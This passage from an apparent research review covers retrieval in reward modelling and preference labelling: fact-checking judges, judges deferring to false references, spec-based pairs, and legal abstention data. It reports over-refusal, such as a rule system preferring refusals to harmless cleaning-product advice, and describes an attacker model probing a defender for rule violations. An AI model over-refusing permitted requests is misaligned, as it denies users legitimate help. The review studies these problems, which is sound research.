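On general chat and safety prompts, agreement fell by less than 2 points, partly because the system sent 74% of these pairs to the ordinary judge. Findeis and colleagues then examined 30 pairs on which the system had used tools and chosen wrongly, and found that it had picked the wrong tool in nine. Some of the prompts made harmful requests, so the better response was a refusal, but the system fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one. Training on such a label would teach the model to comply with the request.

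When GPT-4o could search and run code but had no three-step process to follow, its agreement didn't noticeably improve on any of four datasets, and with the ArenaHard prompt it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Newer models may need less guidance. Findeis and colleagues measured only agreement and didn't train a model on the labels.

### RewardAgent and the training gains it produced

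Peng and colleagues did train on their system's labels. The system, RewardAgent, starts with the score from an ordinary reward model called ArmoRM and adds up to two checks:

reward = ArmoRM score + factuality score + instruction score.

A language model reads the prompt and decides which checks apply. To check whether the responses follow instructions, it writes a short program to test each strict requirement, such as a word limit. To check facts, it finds one key contradiction between the two responses and writes a search query to resolve it. It then gathers evidence and scores both responses. This takes far fewer searches than checking every claim.

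By default, though, RewardAgent's "evidence" comes from the model's memory. When Peng and colleagues added Google search, its average score on three tests of reward models fell from 72.5 to 70.3 with GPT-4o mini and from 63.2 to 62.5 with Llama 3. All four scores were still higher than the 56.5 that ArmoRM scored alone. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop. Some of it may be chance, because scores on small sets of instruction-following pairs also moved by about 10 points, in both directions.

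The training experiment used DPO on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The candidate responses came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of responses by various models, and from Zephyr itself. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

| Responses | Labels | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
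| None (before DPO) | – | 54.8 | 39.5 | 28.8 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 (original) | 54.0 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 29.9 | 58.6 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 30.5 | 59.4 |
| Zephyr's own | ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 30.4 | 52.7 |
| Zephyr's own | RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 31.3 | 58.2 |

MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. With Zephyr's own responses, RewardAgent's labels led to higher scores than ArmoRM's on all four tests. On TriviaQA, ArmoRM's labels lowered the model's accuracy by 3.2 points, while RewardAgent's left it about the same.

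Peng and colleagues mention no search engine in this experiment, and they used the version of RewardAgent built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its factuality labels therefore probably came from that small model's memory. If so, the gains show that comparing specific claims and running programs helps, but not whether retrieval does.

### OpenRM, a judge trained to search

In *Can External Validation Tools* and RewardAgent, the researchers wrote the procedure that the judge follows. *OpenReward* instead trains OpenRM, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, to decide when to search and what to search for. OpenRM can search Wikipedia and arXiv, a public archive of research papers.

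The training data is about 27,000 synthetic pairs. A stronger model reads a document and writes a question about it, then answers the question once with the document and once without. As in FLAME's experiment and RACE-Align, the answer written with the document is always labeled as preferred, but here the labels train a judge instead of a model that writes answers.

OpenRM learns through GRPO, the algorithm that Binary RAR uses. It earns 1 point for choosing the labelled response, and another 0.5 if it also used a suitable search tool. When the researchers rewarded only correct choices, the model mostly stopped searching and its accuracy fell. When they also rewarded tool use after wrong choices, it searched far too much.

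On new pairs made in the same way, OpenRM chose the labelled response 91% of the time. RM-R1, a judge that reasons but doesn't search, did so 68% of the time after being trained on the same pairs as OpenRM. Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools, the best of the general models tested, scored 63%.

There are two reasons to doubt the 91%. First, OpenRM may have learned to recognise answers written without a document. In the published example, one response begins with a remark that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic. Second, some of the labels may be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1, judging without tools, picked the response labelled as better in only 33% of the medical pairs. It may be a poor judge of medical answers, or many answers written from documents may have been no better than those written without them.

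On two existing tests with pairs from other sources, OpenRM averaged 78.5%. RRM-7B, a judge that doesn't search, averaged 78.1%, so OpenRM's advantage in accuracy nearly disappeared. But OpenRM was trained on far less data than RRM-7B, which used 420,000 examples, and RRM-7B's training data overlapped much more with one of the tests.

The researchers then had OpenRM and RM-R1 select pairs from UltraFeedback and trained two small Qwen2.5 models on each selection with DPO.

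| Model | Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (before DPO) | 32.2 | 38.2 | 42.3 | 37.6 |
| 3B | RM-R1 | 32.1 | 38.2 | 43.7 | 38.0 |
| 3B | OpenRM | 34.0 | 38.6 | 44.6 | 39.0 |
| 7B | None (before DPO) | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| 7B | RM-R1 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| 7B | OpenRM | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

OpenRM's selections beat RM-R1's by about one point on average. The larger model gained nothing on TriviaQA, the test that depends most directly on factual recall. OpenRM and RM-R1 differ in training data and methods, so search may not explain the difference. The researchers also don't report how much results varied between training runs.

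### Which claims the judge checks

RewardAgent looks for contradictions between the two responses, so it would catch the number of storeys in the Pisa pair, which one response gives as nine and the other as eight. It could miss the claim about sabotage because the other response doesn't address it. Invented details often have no counterpart in the other response, and RewardAgent checks only one difference per pair. The fact-checker built by Findeis and colleagues covers more, but it depends on a model to list the claims and skip those it classifies as unverifiable by search.

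A judge that chooses its own searches may not test any specific claim. *OpenReward* includes an example in which two responses describe foreign influences on Romanian culture. The judge, OpenRM, first wrote that response A was more detailed. It then searched for the general topic and found material on Slavic influences, which gave it little reason to change its assessment. It chose A, again citing its detail.

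Other systems search only when the judge is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges decide whether single answers were correct. If the judge is confident without searching, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web and asks the judge again, and it abstains if the judge is still unsure. The researchers set both confidence thresholds using questions with known answers, to keep the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong below a chosen limit.

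With the error rate limited to 20%, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge could rule on 82% of the answers in one set of questions when it searched, compared with 7% from memory alone. But searching made judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. Three months later, the same queries returned fewer than half of the same pages by the researchers' overlap measure, though the error rate stayed within the limit.

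The weakness is in the verdicts the judge reaches without searching. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge settled 45% of TriviaQA answers from memory. The error limit applies to all accepted verdicts together, so the confident ones can be wrong more often than the rest. If a model repeats the same false answer in every sample, as in the cases Tan, Sun and colleagues studied, the judge may be confident enough to skip the search that would correct it.

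### How the judge words the query

The fact-checker built by Findeis and colleagues starts its search from a claim in the response, such as "the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys". RewardAgent writes its query from the contradiction between two responses, so both can influence the wording. In *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), judges check a single answer instead of comparing two. The system writes its first query from the question alone, so the answer can't influence that query's wording. Later queries draw on the evidence found so far and on notes about how that evidence fits the answer.

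SAGE's judges agreed with people much more often than judges without search did. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers to questions that require combining several facts, search raised its agreement with people beyond chance from 0.38 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. In 23 of 100 disagreements with people that the researchers examined, SAGE had misread the question and written a poor search query.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a user's mistaken belief affects a model's search. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. In some runs, the question came with a remark that the user believed a particular wrong answer but wasn't sure and wanted it checked. The table shows how many percentage points three rates fell compared with runs without the remark.

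| Model | Correct answers | Searches that found opposing evidence | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the opposing documents. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but opened them less often, while GLM-5 opened them and still got more answers wrong. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, so the problem isn't common to all recent models.

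A candidate response could influence a judge much as the user's remark did, but seeing two competing answers may weaken that influence. The remark's effect may also come from deference to the user. When models had to state their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, but those guesses were about fictional events, so they were probably weaker than a belief learned in training.

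Telling the judge to look for evidence against its leading answer can help, but not reliably. It raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23, but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though that model opened more opposing documents. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar habit in eleven models playing a game where they proposed number sequences to discover a hidden rule. The models often tested sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could disprove it. Prompting against this raised their success rate from 42% to 56%.

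### Whether evidence overrides memory

Even a well-worded search doesn't help if the judge rejects what it finds. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a response to grade against it, then replaced the reference with a false one. The judges were instructed to follow the reference, so they should have passed a response that matched the false answer.

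GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, when it was given false references drawn at random from other questions. It fell by 22 points with plausible false references. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only about 2 points with random references and 1 with plausible ones.

Lee and colleagues tested whether memory was the cause by taking questions that a judge itself answered wrongly and using its wrong answer as the false reference. The gap in accuracy almost vanished, so the judges could follow a false reference when it matched their own answer. They resisted false references most on facts that never change and least on facts that change quickly, where their memory was probably weaker.

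A judge that searches the open web often benefits from resisting false evidence. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a judge favors its memory over a supplied text, not how often it reaches the truth. But the same tendency would cause errors when the page is right and the judge's memory is wrong, which is the case retrieval is supposed to fix.

Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points with random references, though it helped somewhat with plausible ones. Models trained to reason before answering did better. The ordinary version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 49 points, while the reasoning version lost 14.

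## Retrieving human judgements and written rules instead of facts

A web search can show how many storeys the Leaning Tower of Pisa has, but it can't settle most questions of tone, harm or helpfulness. Suppose someone writes that their father has died and asks for help with an email requesting time off work. No encyclopedia passage can establish whether a complete, correct template is better than a shorter response that begins with condolences.

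An AI judge can still choose between responses, but its preferences may differ from people's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges' preferences on long answers differed substantially from people's. To give the judge an outside standard, a system can retrieve people's decisions about similar pairs, or rules that people wrote.

### Labelling new pairs from similar human decisions

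Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human decisions with AI labelling in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all of them containing text written by language models. They then tried to identify which labels to trust, and trained eight reward models on the result.

In the early stage, language models describe each pair with five preference attributes:

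- the type of task, such as seeking advice;
- whether the preference is objective or subjective;
- how controversial it is;
- the qualities a user would want, such as warmth and brevity;
- a guideline for judging this particular pair.

For the email, the guideline might favour a response that acknowledges the death, as long as the template is usable. Human annotators check and edit the attributes, then choose the better response. They must use a search engine for factual questions and may consult AI models, but they make the final decision. Fewer than 20 people labelled this "gold" set over about nine months. At their average of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, it would contain roughly 100,000 pairs.

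The pipeline then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a reward model on pairs labelled by AI judges and tests it on the gold set.
2. Where the reward model disagrees with the human label or is unsure, software retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. For each new pair, the software finds similar pairs in the gold set and puts up to eight of them, with their human labels, in the AI judges' input. Several models judge the pair repeatedly, and the pipeline combines their votes.
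4. People label more pairs for the gold set.

The search in step 2 returns more pairs where the reward model does worse. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the human label, the number of pairs it retrieves is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

The software therefore retrieves eight similar pairs after a wrong prediction, three after a correct prediction at 70% confidence, and one after a correct prediction at 90%. It finds similar pairs by comparing their prompts and attributes, not their responses. For the email, it would look for other requests that call for tact, even if their responses had little in common with A and B.

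The human work stops after eight rounds and just under a million pairs. For the remaining pairs, the pipeline keeps an existing label if it matches the reward model's preference. Otherwise the AI judges choose the label, again using retrieved gold examples. Another filter keeps a pair only if its existing label matches the preference of a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and also matches that of either the main reward model or the AI judges.

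The pipeline kept 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues asked people to check a sample of them, and the checkers agreed with 86% of the labels. If that rate held for all 26 million, people would disagree with about 3.6 million labels. The data was still good enough to train useful reward models. Reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it raised a Llama-3.1 model's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9. An earlier Skywork reward model more than three times the size raised the average to 34.4.

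### What the retrieved examples add

More data alone contributed almost nothing. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve on the starting reward model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues tested the other parts of the pipeline only in the first round, because testing them in all eight rounds would have taken too long. Filtering by AI judges without human examples raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Retrieved examples added 0.9 points, but the paper is unclear about whether that is compared with AI labels alone or with the human-curated data.

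Another experiment ran for all eight rounds. It compared the full pipeline with a version that had no human guidance.

| Training data | Score at the start | Score after round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

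Human guidance clearly helped, but the version without it lacked both the human labels and the retrieved examples, so the gap between the two versions doesn't show how much each contributed.

The most direct evidence for retrieval comes from relabelling the gold set and counting how often each method matched the original human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
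| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

Retrieval added 6 points on objective pairs and 7 on subjective ones. But the retrieved examples came from the same gold set as the test pairs, so a close match could have revealed the answer. The gain on unfamiliar requests may be smaller.

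Annotators also used AI assistants to help produce the gold labels, so the labels were not purely human. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators had the attributes, and to 74.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants. Those assistants included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which also served as AI judges. The judges may therefore have learned from examples that they had helped to label.

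About three-quarters of the pairs also have attributes that classify them as objective rather than a matter of taste. Annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any pair they couldn't decide on. The email would be a minority case in this dataset, and if A and B were close, the pair might not be included at all.

### Building pairs from a written specification

Some developers publish a model specification, a long document setting out how their models should behave. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's specification to generate preference pairs. Their system, SpecAlign, samples sets of 8 to 13 rules from the document instead of searching it for rules relevant to a prompt. Each set covers every stage of handling a request, includes both prohibitions and requirements, and spans different subjects. The system then sorts the rules by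 priority, in case they conflict. One set includes rules to be warm and gentle, to keep refusals short, and to show "big-picture thinking" that helps with the user's long-term goals.

SpecAlign makes a pair in three steps:

1. A planner model reads a starting scenario and the rules, and works out how to provoke a violation. It also sees three successful attempts from earlier, which software retrieves for their similarity to the current case and their variety. This is the system's only retrieval.
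2. An attacker model writes a message and a defender model answers it. A judge checks the answer against the rules. If it finds no violation, the attacker tries again, up to five times in all.
3. The first answer that breaks a rule becomes the rejected response. The model that will be trained then answers the same message with the rules in its input, and this becomes the preferred response.

The saved prompt contains the attacker's message but not the rules, so the trained model has to learn to follow the rules without seeing them. Rules, like the shopping hints that Ibrahim and colleagues used, should carry over more easily than the facts in FLAME's biographies.

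Wang and colleagues built ten sets of rules and trained three models on each, using between 277 and 720 pairs per set. Compliance, scored from 0 to 1, rose in all 30 cases. The average went from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. More frequent refusals don't explain these gains. Qwen3-8B refused 51% of harmless prompts that looked unsafe before training, and between 31% and 36% after. The evidence on side effects is limited, though, because most of the side-effect scores move in steps of 1.7 points, which suggests tests of only 59 prompts.

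The team didn't compare sampled rules with rules chosen for their relevance, so the gains don't show whether retrieving rules would help. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes work by Li and others that comes closer to retrieval because it selects, for each pair of responses, the safety rules on which the two differ most.

A published example from SpecAlign shows how much depends on the judge. The attacker asks how the director of a failing clinic should respond to a donor who will pay only if a private client gets priority. The defender recommends treating patients by medical need, and warns that accepting could damage the community's trust and the clinic's mission in the long term. The judge still finds a violation, because the answer doesn't show enough big-picture thinking about the user's long-term goals. In another example,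 someone asks whether to put responsibilities aside to make art, and the judge accepts a brief suggestion to keep a healthy balance as enough big-picture thinking. The judge applied the same rule more strictly to the clinic answer, which became a rejected response.

Wang and colleagues checked the final labels with two doctoral students and GPT-5.2, and all three agreed on 93.7% of the sample. This measures agreement among the raters, which isn't quite the same as the labels' accuracy. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an independent rater, but their cost breakdown also lists it as the judge that looked for violations.

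### Retrieving preferences when the model answers

RAG-Pref also retrieves past preferences, but it uses them to guide an answer and produces no training data. Halloran designed it mainly to make AI agents refuse malicious requests that sound harmless (*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). When a request arrives, the system retrieves the closest matches from a collection of preferred responses and a separate collection of rejected ones. It puts both groups in the model's input, with an instruction to follow the preferred examples and avoid the rejected ones. For the email, the model might see a tactful reply to one bereaved person and a brusque reply to another.

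The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are supplied. On the malicious requests, RAG-Pref raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 35% to 95% by supplying relevant examples with each request, while DPO training on the same preference data raised it only to 43%.

Halloran also tested five versions of a Llama 3 model on the everyday requests in AlpacaEval 2. RAG-Pref raised their length-adjusted win rates by 0.3 to 10.4 points. The DPO-trained version's win rate rose from 14.5% to 21.8% with preferred examples alone, and to 24.8% with rejected ones as well. The examples came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 originally labelled, so the retrieved preferences were an AI judge's. These tests didn't use the collection of refusals, so they don't show whether retrieving refusals would make a model refuse harmless requests.

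### Whose standard it is and who applies it

In all three systems, a model has to apply the standard that people set, for example by deciding which features of an earlier case matter in the new one or whether a reply is gentle enough. The model's own values can affect these decisions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, including one of each that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When these two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

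Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference between the two families persisted. One of their datasets was also the starting point for Skywork-Reward-V2. The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline combines votes from several AI judges to limit the influence of any one model, but much of its large-scale filtering relies on a single reward model, whose inherited values could decide close cases.

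Lyu and Rahmani tried to limit the model's role. In their system, a Llama model answers fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as the topic and whether the response is a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turn these answers into verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines the label. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored answers without running the model again. But the model can still answer incorrectly, and the rules can be too broad. One rule treats any informative answer to a how-to request on a sensitive topic as harmful. If the model classifies a question about disposing of old cleaning products as chemistry, the system will prefer a refusal to useful advice. A model trained on 465 pairs labelled this way refused 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, although it may have refused some of them before training.

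The people who set the standard have biases too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may reflect their annotators' demographics and culture, and that asking them to follow a guideline for each pair may leave out minority preferences. If those few annotators mostly liked brisk emails, retrieval would help the AI judges apply that taste consistently to millions of pairs. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) makes the choice of person adjustable by showing the judge examples from one evaluator at a time, so the same two emails could get different labels depending on whose past decisions the judge sees.

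With a written specification, whoever writes the rules makes that choice, and this is usually the company that provides the model. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce any biases in the specification, and that their method gives providers more control over the model's values. They recommend outside oversight of how companies write these documents.

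## Preference data for legal questions with missing evidence

FactTune and Binary RAR use documents to check which claims are accurate. But some systems are allowed to answer only from the documents they retrieve, so which response is better depends on what the search returns. Suppose someone asks a legal research tool whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The tool should answer if the search returns the rule on excusing jurors, and abstain if it returns only unrelated passages. It should abstain even if the model could state the rule from its training, because a lawyer can't check an answer that has no source.

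In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used this principle to create preference pairs about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They trained reward models on the pairs but did not test whether the trained models write better answers themselves.

### Ordinary reward models prefer an answer

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2024) is the first benchmark for reward models in retrieval-augmented generation. Some of its 1,485 response pairs test whether a model prefers an abstention when the documents don't contain the answer. The best of 45 models chose the preferred response in 78.3% of all pairs, and several models scored above 80% on the abstention pairs.

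Later results were much worse. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses, usually similar in length. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better response in both orders the pair can be shown, so guessing scores 25%. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% overall, with 96.0% on pairs where answering was right and 48.4% on pairs where abstaining was right.

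Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, ran four ordinary reward models on the same benchmark. These models score each response separately, so random guessing would pick the better response half the time. The models mostly favoured whichever response answered the question. They chose an answer over a needless abstention in 79% to 93% of cases, but a correct abstention over an invented answer in only 8% to 31%.

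Coman and colleagues then built 4,000 preference pairs with retrieved documents from an existing question-answering dataset. Models trained on these pairs chose the correct abstention in 66% to 83% of cases and still recognised needless abstentions. Their overall accuracy was 70% to 75%, compared with 52% to 57% for models trained without the documents and the factuality labels that depend on them.

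However, the new models did worse than ordinary ones on RAG-RewardBench. Coman and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, with some evidence. When they deleted its documents, the ordinary models' scores fell by only 3 to 5 points, so those models could choose most of the preferred responses without checking them against any source.

### Six sets of passages for each question

The legal questions come from *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026). The benchmark divides the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work for judges in Victoria, Australia, into 4,876 passages. Experts wrote 100 questions about the book. Each question has a reference answer and one marked supporting passage.

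Franzone and colleagues gave each question six contexts of ten passages. Three contain the supporting passage and nine distractors, and the other three contain only distractors. They chose the distractors at random, by shared words (BM25), or by similarity of meaning, and excluded passages from the same part of the book as the supporting passage. If the supporting passage is in section 5.7.3, for example, no distractor can come from section 5.7.

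Four generators (Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Ministral 3 14B) responded to every question in every context, producing 2,400 responses. Without the supporting passage, the generators abstained 95% of the time when the distractors were random, but only about 74% when a search had chosen them, because passages on the right subject made the models more likely to answer.

Training on the same questions with and without sufficient evidence helps prevent a model from deciding whether to answer by recognizing the dataset. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model on answerable questions from one type of dataset and unanswerable questions from another. The model learned to tell the datasets apart, so it answered 63% of unanswerable questions from the first type and abstained on 62% of answerable questions from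 the second. When every question appeared with both sufficient and insufficient evidence, those rates fell to 18% and 8%.

### How the label reverses

GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, labels each response on up to four properties, in an order adapted from ContextualJudgeBench:

1. **Behaviour:** whether the response attempts an answer or abstains.
2. **Faithfulness:** whether the passages support its claims.
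3. **Correctness:** whether it reaches the same conclusion as the reference answer.
4. **Completeness:** whether it includes the essential rule, condition or exception.

If the context includes the supporting passage, the pipeline labels each pair by the first property on which the two responses differ, and it prefers an attempt to an abstention. If the passage is missing, the pipeline considers only whether each response attempts an answer or abstains, and it prefers the abstention. It discards ties.

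For the question about the juror, the supporting passage says that a court may excuse someone who can't consider the case impartially. One generator answers "No", because the passage doesn't require the court to do so. Another abstains, saying the context is insufficient. "No" is preferred when the passage is present, but when it is missing, the abstention is preferred and "No" is rejected, even though the law hasn't changed.

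Checking behaviour first avoids a problem with some faithfulness scores. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that a standard score, tested on 20 responses, counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. But with this order, a false or unsupported answer ranks above an abstention whenever the supporting passage is present. With random distractors, the generators attempted an answer 78.5% of the time, but only 64.0% of all responses were fully supported, correct and complete. Nearly one attempt in five therefore failed at least one of these criteria, and would still rank above an abstention.

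The pipeline made 3,600 comparisons and kept 1,220 pairs.

| What decided the label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answering, with the passage present | 610 |
| Abstaining, with the passage missing | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

In 957 pairs (78%), the label depends only on whether a response answers the question. The dataset is therefore much less useful for training a model to tell a good legal answer from a bad one.

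### What four judges can agree on

Franzone and colleagues had three more models, from Meta, Google and Nvidia, label all 2,400 responses. When they rebuilt the pairs from these labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and 1.2% reversed. The rest presumably became ties.

Most of this stability comes from the easy pairs, those decided by behaviour, which kept their direction 99.8% of the time. Only about 164 of the other 263 pairs, or 62%, kept theirs. The judges agreed least on faithfulness. They gave the same label 84% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most responses were fully supported. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.38, where 1 is perfect.

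Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a stronger judge found many more unsupported additions than a weaker one in the same responses. Several lenient judges could therefore all pass an answer that adds a legal condition the passages don't mention. All four judges here also used the same reference answers, so an error in a reference answer would mislead them all.

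A more serious risk is that some "unanswerable" contexts may contain the answer. The pipeline treats a context as unanswerable whenever the marked passage and its neighbours are missing, and no judge checked whether the remaining passages answered the question. Butler and Butler acknowledge that other passages can be relevant, and their results suggest that this is common. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 of the 100 questions correctly, and the retrieved passages supported 96 of its answers, so at least 73 answers were both correct and supported. The search had found the marked passage for only 52 questions, so at least 21 answers were correct and supported without it, according to the AI judge that graded them.

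Removing the neighbouring passages should make this rarer, but the book may discuss the same rule elsewhere. If it does, the pipeline will reject an answer that the context supports, and all four judges will agree, because they only have to recognise that one response answers and the other abstains. Zhang and colleagues did have people check contexts from which a model had tried to remove the answer, and the checkers kept only 76% to 79%. Franzone and colleagues used a different method, so their error rate may be lower, but they acknowledge that legal experts still need to check the data.

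### How length became a false signal

An abstention usually takes one short sentence, while a legal answer needs an explanation. When answering was right, the preferred response averaged 94 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected one averaged 11. When abstaining was right, the preferred response averaged 12 tokens and the rejected one averaged 104.

Franzone and colleagues trained language models with DPO and used the probability of each response as its reward. The usual score is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.5, a 94-token answer scores −47 and an 11-token abstention scores −5.5. The abstention scores higher whether or not the rule on jurors is in the context. For the legal test, the researchers divided each total by the number of tokens, but DPO still trains on the total.

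Length also predicts the labels. If the averages hold for individual pairs, always choosing the longer response would match the label about 61% of the time. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends reporting, for any benchmark, the score that a method would get if it ignored the content of the responses, as this one does. Its developers had accidentally assigned prompt templates in a pattern that revealed every correct answer, and none of their checks had caught it.

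To balance the lengths, Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses:

- If the passage was present, a confident answer of two or three sentences, written without the passages, replaced the rejected abstention.
- If the passage was missing, the preferred abstention grew to two or three sentences explaining what was missing.
- Fuller but still incomplete answers replaced bare ones such as "No."

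This removes much of the length signal but also changes what a model learns from the pairs. The rejected response to the juror question was a needless abstention and is now an invented answer. If the rewriting covered most such pairs, abstentions now appear almost only on the preferred side. A model could get the pairs with an abstention right by always favouring it, without checking the passages. It could get many of the other pairs right by rejecting text that sounds like Ministral-8B. RACE-Align has the same kind of confound.

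### What the gains measure

The table shows how often each model gave the preferred legal response the higher score.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Both | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| ContextualJudgeBench and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

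The largest gain was 25.6 points, for Ministral-8B. But the researchers had rewritten the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so any shortcut learned from the training data would also work on the test. Ministral-8B had also written much of the new text, but that can't fully explain the gains, because Gemma gained 19.6 points. The 280 test pairs come from only about 20 questions, so the results are less certain than if each pair came from a different question.

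ContextualJudgeBench provides a better check because nobody rewrote its test pairs. After training on both datasets, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 78% when abstaining was right and from 74% to 93% when answering was right, so it had not simply learned to favour abstentions. But the training data included 1,600 pairs from the same benchmark. Length-balancing the legal pairs didn't help, as the model scored 73.7% overall with the original pairs and 72.7% with the balanced ones.

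The model still tended to favour short responses. Franzone and colleagues examined 40 of its errors on this benchmark, and in 55% of them it had preferred a less complete answer, typically a shorter one.

They then tested the models on US law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had answered "Yes" to almost everything. Afterwards, it was right on 60.7% of the questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and 74.2% of those whose correct answer was "No". With the original mix of questions, those rates would give an overall accuracy of only about 67%, not 70.4%, so they may come from a different set of questions or another run.

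Two Qwen models gained only 2 to 3 points on the housing questions. On 117 bar exam questions, Ministral-8B got five more right, a gain of 4.3 points, and the Qwen models together got one more right. Training on Victorian criminal law may have helped Ministral-8B read US statutes, but correcting its tendency to answer "Yes" could account for some of the gain. Both US tests supply the relevant legal text with every question, so they don't show whether the models learned to recognise missing evidence in another country's law.

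## Search models that favour the answer they already know

Retrieved documents count as outside evidence because the generator didn't write them, but the retriever decides which ones a judge reads. Many retrievers are built on language models. If a retriever tends to return pages that agree with what it learned in training, the evidence is less independent than it looks, even if people wrote every page.

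### How a language model becomes a retriever

A dense retriever compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers, instead of by shared words. It can therefore match a question about someone's nationality with a page about their citizenship.

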